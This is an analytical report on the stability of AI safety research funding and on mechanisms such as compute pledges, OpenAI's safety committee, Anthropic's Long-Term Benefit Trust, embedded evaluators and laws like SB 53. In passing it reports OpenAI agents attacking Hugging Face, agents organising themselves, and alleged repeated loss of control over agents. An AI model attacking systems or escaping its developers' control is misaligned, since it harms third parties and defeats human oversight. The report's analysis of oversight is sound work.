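When a company goes bankrupt, its administrators can sometimes sue to recover earlier payments for its creditors. FTX's administrators looked into $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, according to Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade*. They also reached a settlement with Effective Ventures, a charity that had received roughly $22 million. In a forum thread started by habryka, one commenter noted that, according to the settlement papers, it would be uneconomical to sue many of the smaller groups to which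 Effective Ventures had passed money on. The deadline for new claims against grantees didn't expire until November 2024, according to Molly (2024), in *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired*. For two years, then, a small organisation might have worried about having to return money it had already spent on salaries.

FTX's grantees faced the loss of future income and a claim on past income at the same time, with no notice. A company that closes a safety team doesn't normally ask its staff to repay past salaries. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's old exit agreement, which put departing employees' vested equity at risk.

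Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave $753,162 to help individual grantees move to other work. It recorded its support for affected organisations separately, so its total support was larger. Having one dominant funder helped because it was big enough to step in when another funder failed. If Coefficient Giving failed, no other philanthropist on Manifund's list would be big enough to do the same.

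### New names and new orders for government institutes

Government funding doesn't depend on anyone's personal wealth, but elections and appointments can change what it pays for. Britain's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study dangers such as AI-designed weapons and the loss of control over a superintelligent system. It was also meant to study social harms such as misinformation and bias, according to Meyer (2025).

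The Labour government that took office in July 2024 renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. He created a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office and pointed to other government programmes on bias. He also wrote that risks might come from the models themselves, so research on losing control of AI still had a place.

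How much this changed depended on a researcher's subject. Those testing models for help with chemical weapons could carry on much as before, but those studying bias had to expect to change subject or employer. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus had been on security from the start, Fortune (2025) reported. Kyle said that the work "won't change", but Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

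The institute's resources have grown under its new name. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, says the institute received £240 million in 2025 and puts its annual budget at about £66 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, amid concern over that year's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

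The American institute also lost the word "safety" from its name, but it has fared much worse. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the Biden-era US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick on Transforming the U.S* (2025) told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The word "demonstrable" could leave little room for alignment research, much of which concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

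Collin Burns, the lead author of the Superalignment team's weak-to-strong paper, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and held the post for four days. The White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, although testing continued, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

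By November the administration had renamed the centre again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had no permanent director and was still not publishing. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had a new informal role in overseeing it, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). Critics fear officials will soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

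The centre's regular budget has held steady. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre lost leaders and the freedom to publish because of the change of president, but it kept that funding. The budget is small. The Associated Press puts it at an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer reports a smaller gap, of almost six times, probably because it counts a loan that brings the American figure to about $15 million.

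A steady budget also makes it hard to react to events. In the week OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Representative Jay Obernolte said the centre would eventually need nearly $100 million a year. His own bill offered $20 million and Congress hadn't passed it, whereas OpenAI could move staff and computing power in days.

### Company money for outsiders

AI companies also pay for research by people they don't employ. In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants. Universities, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Five months later OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, which had set the programme's agenda, though researchers who already had their money could presumably finish their projects.

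In 2026 OpenAI started a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers. This kind of commitment costs a company little money and is easy to end quietly. If priorities change, the company honours the fellowships it has awarded and doesn't open another round, so there is no closure to report.

Something similar has happened to the safety fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It began in October 2023 with more than $10 million and had handed out most of it by the end of 2025. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down. The companies had far more money by then, and that summer's accidents had given them strong reasons to spend it on safety. Some were funding safety research in other ways. Google DeepMind and several other funders offered up to $10 million for work on multi-agent safety, a subject on which Delaney and Guest had found no company papers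 in 2024. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, promised computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

The UK institute's Alignment Project is better designed to protect individual researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and philanthropic funders have contributed to a common fund that now exceeds £27 million. Because the money is pooled, a company that dislikes one project's findings can't easily cut off that project, though it can decline to contribute next time. Manifund found no published figures for each contributor, so outsiders can't tell how much the fund would lose if one company withdrew.

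The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, is harder to classify because it owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba runs its work on AI risks. Manifund expects it to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. The Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but it hadn't published a list of them by 1 November. Its grantees won't answer to OpenAI's managers, but their funding will depend heavily on what OpenAI is worth.

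### What outsiders still need from the companies

An outside researcher with a secure salary can still need a company's permission to study its models. The companies' own safety reports are the best evidence that access matters. Transformer, a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both listed several weaknesses that the UK institute had discovered. The companies had good reason to dispute false findings, so these were probably real. Neither report credited the American centre with any. The centre may have found nothing, or the companies may not have mentioned what it found.

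Limited access can weaken a finding. METR tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025. METR warned that o3 might be more capable than its tests showed, because it had relatively little time and used only simple software to help the model carry out tasks. The dates OpenAI chose for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack excluded most of the missed warnings.

Short tests are most misleading when they find nothing. A tester who gets a model to help with a weapon after two days has found a real danger, but if she fails, a patient attacker might still succeed after two months. A company that gives outsiders little time can therefore report a reassuring result without anyone lying.

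Companies' terms of use generally forbid customers from trying to get dangerous material out of a model, but a researcher testing its safeguards has to do exactly that. Without special permission, she could lose her account in the middle of a project. She can avoid this risk by studying models that are free to download, since nobody can withdraw a copy she already has, but she may miss problems that appear only in the most advanced private models.

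A university group may have enough computing power to run many experiments on small models, but not to train a frontier model and see how misbehaviour develops. Companies sometimes offer credits for using their models instead. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits and access for a new British biosecurity programme, to which the government is contributing £165 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). At stated value, the companies could therefore supply more than half of the programme's resources. But credits from OpenAI are useful only for work on OpenAI's models, and they probably cost the company less than their stated value.

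Outside organisations also lose staff to the companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. CAISI's entire $10 million budget would cover 18 people at $555,000 a year, the top salary OpenAI advertised for its head of Preparedness. Some researchers go the other way, such as Josh Engels, who left DeepMind for METR, but outside organisations can't count on finding enough people who will turn down the money.

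### The four arrangements compared

The table gives typical terms, based mainly on the cases above and in earlier sections. Individual contracts can differ.

| | Company budget | Philanthropic grant | Government institute | Company-funded grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end it | Executives | The donor or fund | Ministers, lawmakers or the White House | The company, usually by not renewing |
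| Notice given | Often little or none | Usually the rest of the grant period; none if the funder collapses | Months for most budgets; days for a director | Usually the rest of the grant period |
| Length of commitment | Reviewed every quarter or year | About six months to three years | One year, or several under a longer settlement | Often one or two years |
| Model access | Earliest and widest | Public models, plus whatever a company allows | Often before release, by voluntary agreement | Public models or credits; sometimes more |
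| Freedom to publish | Employer must approve | Usually high, except under access agreements | Government can stop publication | Depends on the contract and on hopes of another grant |
| Likely causes of loss | A launch, cost cuts or a departing sponsor | Lost wealth, new priorities or a scandal | An election, a reorganisation or political distrust | A strategy shift at the company |

A researcher on a company-funded grant has to find new money when the grant ends, as any grantee does, and whether the company offers more depends on the same executives who control its internal budget. But while the grant lasts, she is independent of the company's launch schedule, unlike an employee.

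### Is outside research more stable?

For a year or two, a researcher whose grant has already been paid is probably less likely to have her work interrupted than one employed by a company. Her funder would have to do something unusual to stop the project, while a company can change an employee's work at an ordinary budget meeting.

Over longer periods, her exposure depends on how often she has to reapply. Suppose a project takes three years and its funder renews 80% of its one-year grants. The project needs two renewals, so its chance of being funded for all three years is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. A single three-year grant needs no renewals. The 64% isn't directly comparable with the earlier, lower estimates of how often an OpenAI safety team survives for three years, because many members of OpenAI's closed teams could move to other jobs in the company, while a researcher who loses a grant may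 have nowhere to move.

Exposure also depends on the subject of the research. A mathematician working on the theory of alignment needs little from any AI company, so a long grant protects nearly everything she depends on. For someone testing unreleased models, a five-year grant makes her salary more secure but does little to protect the research, since she could lose the project next week if the company ends her access.

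Government institutes don't fit the claim well either. The UK institute and its American counterpart are both outside the companies. The UK institute has grown and kept most of its purpose, while the American one has kept its regular budget but lost two directors and its right to publish. The most important factor seems to have been whether the government of the day wanted the institute's advice.

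### Does a mix of funders protect the field?

Having several funders helps when their reasons for withdrawing are unrelated. Suppose a research group gets a third of its money from each of three funders, and each has a 20% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If those risks are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The chance of losing at least one is about 49%, so partial cuts would be common, but the group would rarely have to close.

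Now suppose that one event, with a 10% chance each year, would make all three funders withdraw together, while each funder's overall risk stays at 20%. The group's chance of losing all three rises to just over 10%, more than twelve times as high, so having three funders no longer protects it very well.

A crash in the value of AI companies could be such an event. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI, and Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic. Moskovitz co-founded the company that is now Meta, so his fortune may also be exposed, depending on how many shares he has kept.

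Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy* cites a speculative model in which people connected with Anthropic eventually give between $27 billion and $76 billion to causes linked to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported AI safety. Much of this money could go to causes other than AI safety. But if half of the lower figure went to AI safety over twenty years, the field would receive $675 million a year, more than all the grants Manifund lists for 2025 combined. The field would then be far richer and would depend heavily on Anthropic's share price.

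A crash would probably hurt safety teams inside the companies at the same time. Executives would look for savings just as donors cut grants, so researchers who lost their jobs would be applying to funders with less to give. Government institutes would be less directly affected because their money comes from taxes. That is a good reason to include governments among the funders, despite the trouble at the American centre.

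Wealth from AI shares can also create a conflict of interest, because research that leads to a delay or a strict law could make the donor poorer. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that, by default, it would donate its equity in the AI companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it would have no financial interest in the policies it funds. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. These rules help with the conflict, but they don't protect grantees from a fall in the value of a donor's other investments.

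Funders can also share evaluators. Lowe Lundin runs the fund that replaced the Long-Term Future Fund and is one of the fifteen people who evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons. Several of the old fund's managers planned to keep making grants through Lightcone Commons and another fund. An applicant whose work doesn't impress these evaluators may meet the same objections at more than one fund. Some overlap is hard to avoid because experienced evaluators are scarce, but it makes the number of funds a poor measure of how many independent opinions a researcher can get.

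A mix of funders protects the field from some shocks. Collin Burns lost his government job because the White House distrusted Anthropic, but the White House doesn't control an American philanthropist's grants or the British institute's budget. Varied funding can't protect the field if a company closes its models to outsiders. If OpenAI refuses access to an unreleased model, a nonprofit's researcher, a government tester and an OpenAI fellow who all want to study it have to work on something else.

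## Arrangements meant to protect safety work from changes of strategy

Only OpenAI's reputation backed its 2023 compute pledge. Companies and governments have since tried arrangements that might be more binding, including board committees, evaluators with desks inside the company, and state laws. To judge an arrangement, it helps to know who can revoke it, whether outsiders can see a breach, what consequences the company would face for one, and whether the arrangement has been tested, meaning that it has had to work against the wishes of the people in charge.

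OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team gave the team little protection. Executives could withhold the chips, and by most accounts they did. Nobody could prove that the company had broken the pledge, and it risked only embarrassment if it did.

### A compute pledge that outsiders could check

A checkable version of OpenAI's pledge would have had a fixed base, named teams and quarterly amounts. A company could make a pledge of that kind more reliable like this:

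1. It gives the base, its total computing capacity on a fixed date, to an outside auditor. Suppose this is 100 million chip-hours a year.
2. It publishes a schedule as percentages of that base, for example 5% in the first year, then 10%, 20% and 40%, in equal quarterly amounts.
3. It adjusts for speed, so that three hours on a chip a third as fast count as one hour.
4. It defines the work that counts. Alignment research counts. Product guardrails and the tests a model needs before launch don't, because the company has to pay for those anyway.
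5. Every quarter it publishes how much of the scheduled compute the teams received. The auditor checks this against the records of which jobs ran on which chips, and examines a sample of the jobs.
6. It makes up any shortfall in the next quarter, plus a quarter more. Only directors who don't manage the budget can change the schedule, and they must give a year's notice.

In the first year of this example, the teams are due 1.25 million chip-hours a quarter. If the company reports 1.2 million but the auditor finds that 15% of those hours went to product work, only 1.02 million count. The company is then 0.23 million short and owes about 1.54 million the next quarter. Rivals learn the percentages but not how many chips the company has.

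The rising schedule matters because the base is fixed. If the company's capacity grows 2.5-fold each year, the safety teams' share of it falls from 5% to about 2.6% by the fourth year. Without the rising schedule, it would fall to 0.3%. The company could instead promise 5% of its current capacity, but then the auditor would have to establish a new total every quarter, and the company could understate that total by leaving out rented chips.

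The penalty is the weakest part of this design because executives who have withheld compute once can withhold the extra compute too, unless the directors are willing to step in. The directors could, for instance, block the next big training run until the company has delivered the compute it owes.

The best-known alternative is to set aside a share of the research budget. In *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed that big technology companies spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A share of the budget grows with the company and can pay for staff as well as chips, but it's easier to manipulate. A company with a $9 billion research budget would owe $3 billion. If it reclassified $3 billion of model training as a product cost, it would owe only $2 billion. It could also count training chatbots on human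 feedback, the largest category in Delaney and Guest's review of company papers, as safety work. That might bring it to a third without any new projects.

None of the frontier AI companies appears to publish the share of its compute or research budget that goes to safety. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) comes closest, reporting that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each "expect" to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up independent evaluation. For Anthropic, that averages at least $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of the annualised revenue of $65 billion that the press reported in August. This is an expectation rather than a commitment, and the money is for evaluation, so it does not guarantee funding for Anthropic's own alignment researchers. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more"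 in intervening when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), but nobody can check this without a starting figure.

### Would a fixed commitment pay for the wrong research?

A long-term commitment to safety research can last longer than the plan it was meant to support. In 2023 OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher. By 2026 its urgent problems included agents that organised themselves on a message board and models whose reasoning had become harder to follow. If the company had committed four years of compute to the experiments it listed in 2023, much of that compute might have gone to questions that were no longer the most important.

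But a company can set a funding floor, which guarantees the safety teams a minimum and lets them choose the experiments themselves. With a floor, the researchers who planned to spend the second year on automated alignment research could have studied groups of agents instead, without asking for more chips.

This reply works well when a team's research subject changes, but less well when the team needs a different kind of resource. A team may have plenty of chips but too few engineers, or it may lack political scientists, who need almost no compute. The pledge could let teams exchange some of their chip-hours for money at the market price. Security rules can also stop experiments for weeks, as they did at OpenAI in 2026, so unused hours should carry over.

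A guaranteed minimum can also become a maximum in practice, because a manager who has delivered the scheduled hours can easily refuse a team that asks for more. I expect this to hurt most after an accident, when the team might otherwise have got a large increase.

Some rigidity is intentional, though, because a company under pressure will sometimes have good reasons to move chips away from safety research, and at other times its only reason will be an upcoming launch. People who trust its executives to know the difference will see little need for a floor. The year's notice is a compromise that lets the company change its mind but gives researchers time to finish most experiments.

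### OpenAI's safety committee and its new structure

OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after it dissolved Superalignment. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that Altman led the committee with three other directors. They had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and then made recommendations to the full board. Because Altman was also chief executive, the committee was in a poor position to object to his decisions.

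In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent. Altman left the committee, Zico Kolter became chair, and the committee could now delay a launch until the company addressed the committee's safety concerns. The next month, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team. The committee was also in place when the company closed its Mission Alignment team and when it put safety staff under its research managers. The committee's members may have agreed with all of these changes, but their known powers are over models and safeguards and don't include giving a research team more chips.

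In October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalisation that gave its business a more conventional share structure. The nonprofit that had controlled the business, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of it and Microsoft holds 27%, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). The Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Gioino writes that it gave up 74% of its control, but that figure describes ownership.

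The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop the change, so OpenAI had to negotiate with them. Rob Bonta of California said he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized", in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The terms that Delaware published were more specific:

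- The safety committee stays with the Foundation and can require safeguards, up to halting a release.
- Its chair can't sit on the business's own board, but can attend that board's meetings.
- On safety and security issues, the business's directors must consider only the mission and not investors' returns.
- OpenAI must give notice before it makes significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI can't quietly drop these terms, which makes them stronger than a company policy, but it is less clear whether they cover a safety team's budget. A director could argue that giving alignment research too little compute is a safety issue, and executives could answer that allocating chips is ordinary business. Outsiders would probably not learn of the dispute, because boards meet in private.

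California sued both the Foundation and the business on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The laws cited on its first page are the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the suit isn't an obvious test of the 2025 terms. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

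Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to, which would cost the company far more than bad publicity. But a court could order better monitoring without doing anything for long-term research. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the accusation is true, even a state with subpoena power has had trouble getting information from the company.

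### The missing word in OpenAI's mission statement

In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, released in November 2025, it gave the mission only as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who noticed the change, wrote that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when their missions don't mention it.

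The omission of "safely" is weaker evidence of a change of strategy than it looks. The word appeared in only two years' statements, although earlier ones did mention safe AI, and the new wording closely follows the charter OpenAI published in 2018. The filing also dropped the phrase about financial return. That change may matter more to a safety team, because the team's requests for compute compete with the company's need for revenue.

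Neither phrase gave researchers any rights. Gioino shows that OpenAI changed the statement six times in nine years. Outsiders can see each change, but sometimes only a year later.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has a different check on its leaders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023. The trust owns a special class of stock that lets its trustees elect some of the company's directors, and the number they can elect grows over time to a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They don't set budgets, but the directors they elect can replace the chief executive, who sets them.

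A large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Selling stock to the public could make that easier or harder, depending on how many votes the new shares carry. Outsiders can see which directors the trustees appoint, but not whether those directors ever defended a safety team's budget.

There is no well-known case of the Trust overruling Anthropic's management. The closest thing to a test came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause. The company's policy had required the board to consult the Trust about such changes. Either the trustees accepted the new version or their objections didn't stop it.

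OpenAI's old board used its strongest power when it fired Altman in 2023, but the staff revolt soon undid the decision. Directors who confront a chief executive need support from staff and investors as well as a legal right to act, and the Trust can't guarantee that its directors would have that support.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators with employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This would be a big change. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's (2026) post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR published it in June.

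Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator six days after the pledge. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had also started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, gives the terms. Six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

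Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. METR is at the highest level, and other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's November agreements are narrower than Anthropic's with METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce has six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand what happens inside their models.

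Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and can set different terms for each assessor. OpenAI replied to similar criticism that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Its spokesperson added that assessors can ask to speak to staff OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

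Conversations with staff are especially useful for finding out what has happened to a safety team. Staff might explain, for example, that their team used few chips last quarter because they stopped asking for more after a manager told them not to bother. Computer records would show only the low usage.

An embedded evaluator could audit a compute pledge. Anthropic says evaluators can verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments, and it shares with them sensitive information about compute that it won't publish. But it doesn't appear to have promised its safety teams any particular amount of compute, so evaluators have no such pledge to verify. At OpenAI, thezvi points out, none of the four assignments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices. A cut to a research team's compute would probably fall outside them too.

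Another problem is when evaluators can publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but it would make less sense for a finding that a safety team had lost half its chips, since publishing that helps no attacker and the delay gives executives time to prepare a better-sounding explanation.

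Companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they assess or own part of it. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits that use their own funding avoid this conflict, though a company can still end their access.

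Outside reviewers sometimes publish unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It said that a survey Anthropic relied on, about how people used its models, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Criticism like this somewhat reduces a company's credibility, but the company doesn't have to change anything in response.

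### What the laws require

Laws are harder for an executive to revoke, but they mostly require reporting and testing, which a company can do without paying for any long-term research.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The framework must explain how the company uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit.

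SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company. Nonprofits aren't among the listed recipients, so the law would probably not have protected the conversations at issue in OpenAI's October dismissals. It also wouldn't clearly protect a researcher who reported only that her team had lost its compute, because she would have to connect the loss to such a danger or violation.

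New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It doesn't set a minimum for safety spending either.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a duty to fund safety work. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks. Under the code, senior management must monitor whether the people managing those risks have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Signatories also promise to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

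This gives a safety manager something to cite when asking for more chips. But "appropriate" doesn't specify an amount, and the duty covers the people who manage risks from the company's models, so it may not help a researcher working on systems that nobody will build for five years. Because the details go mostly to the EU's AI Office, the public would also have trouble spotting a breach.

The AI Act allows much larger penalties than SB 53. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. A company with annualised revenue of $40 billion, roughly what the press reported for OpenAI in August, takes in $1 million every 13 minutes. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion at the same revenue. EU officials have been able to impose those fines on developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

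The White House accord of September 2026 has no comparable penalty. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. These pledges are voluntary, and none commits the companies to funding research. The accord may still have had some effect, since OpenAI said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro. However, OpenAI had made a stronger promise before it signed, and a company under criticism can choose which of its promises to be judged by.

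### Putting a pledge inside a law

The table applies the four questions to the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can revoke it | Can outsiders see a breach? | Cost of a breach | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge | OpenAI's executives | No, the wording was too vague | Embarrassment | Yes, and by most accounts it failed |
| Checkable compute pledge | Directors, with a year's notice | Yes, every quarter | Extra compute owed | No company has tried it |
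| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI, after notice to attorneys general | Rarely | Possible legal action | No known case of it blocking a launch |
| Anthropic's Trust | A large majority of stockholders | Appointments only | Possible removal of executives by the board | No known clash with management |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Only what the evaluators can publish | Bad publicity | Too recent |
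| SB 53 | Lawmakers | Partly, through published frameworks | Up to $1 million per violation | Not on resources, which it doesn't cover |
| EU code | A company can leave the code, but not the AI Act | Mostly only the AI Office | Large fines under the AI Act | Not yet on resources |
| White House accord | Any company that signed | Only what companies or evaluators publish | No legal penalty | Too recent |

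Some of these arrangements would work better together. SB 53 doesn't require a company to give its safety teams compute, but it requires the company to follow the framework it publishes. A company could write into that framework how much compute its safety teams will get and when, and let an embedded evaluator check the records. If it gave them less than it had scheduled, or gave it late, California could probably seek a penalty for breaking the framework. If it cut the scheduled amounts, it would have to publish its reasons within 30 days.

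The fine alone wouldn't be a sufficient deterrent. Sixteen missed quarters at $1 million each would total $16 million, while the compute OpenAI pledged in 2023 may have been worth more than a billion dollars. Most of the pressure would come from having to admit the shortfall publicly while the safety team still existed. Companies would also have to adopt this arrangement voluntarily, and California's lawsuit may make them more cautious about putting specific safety promises in writing.
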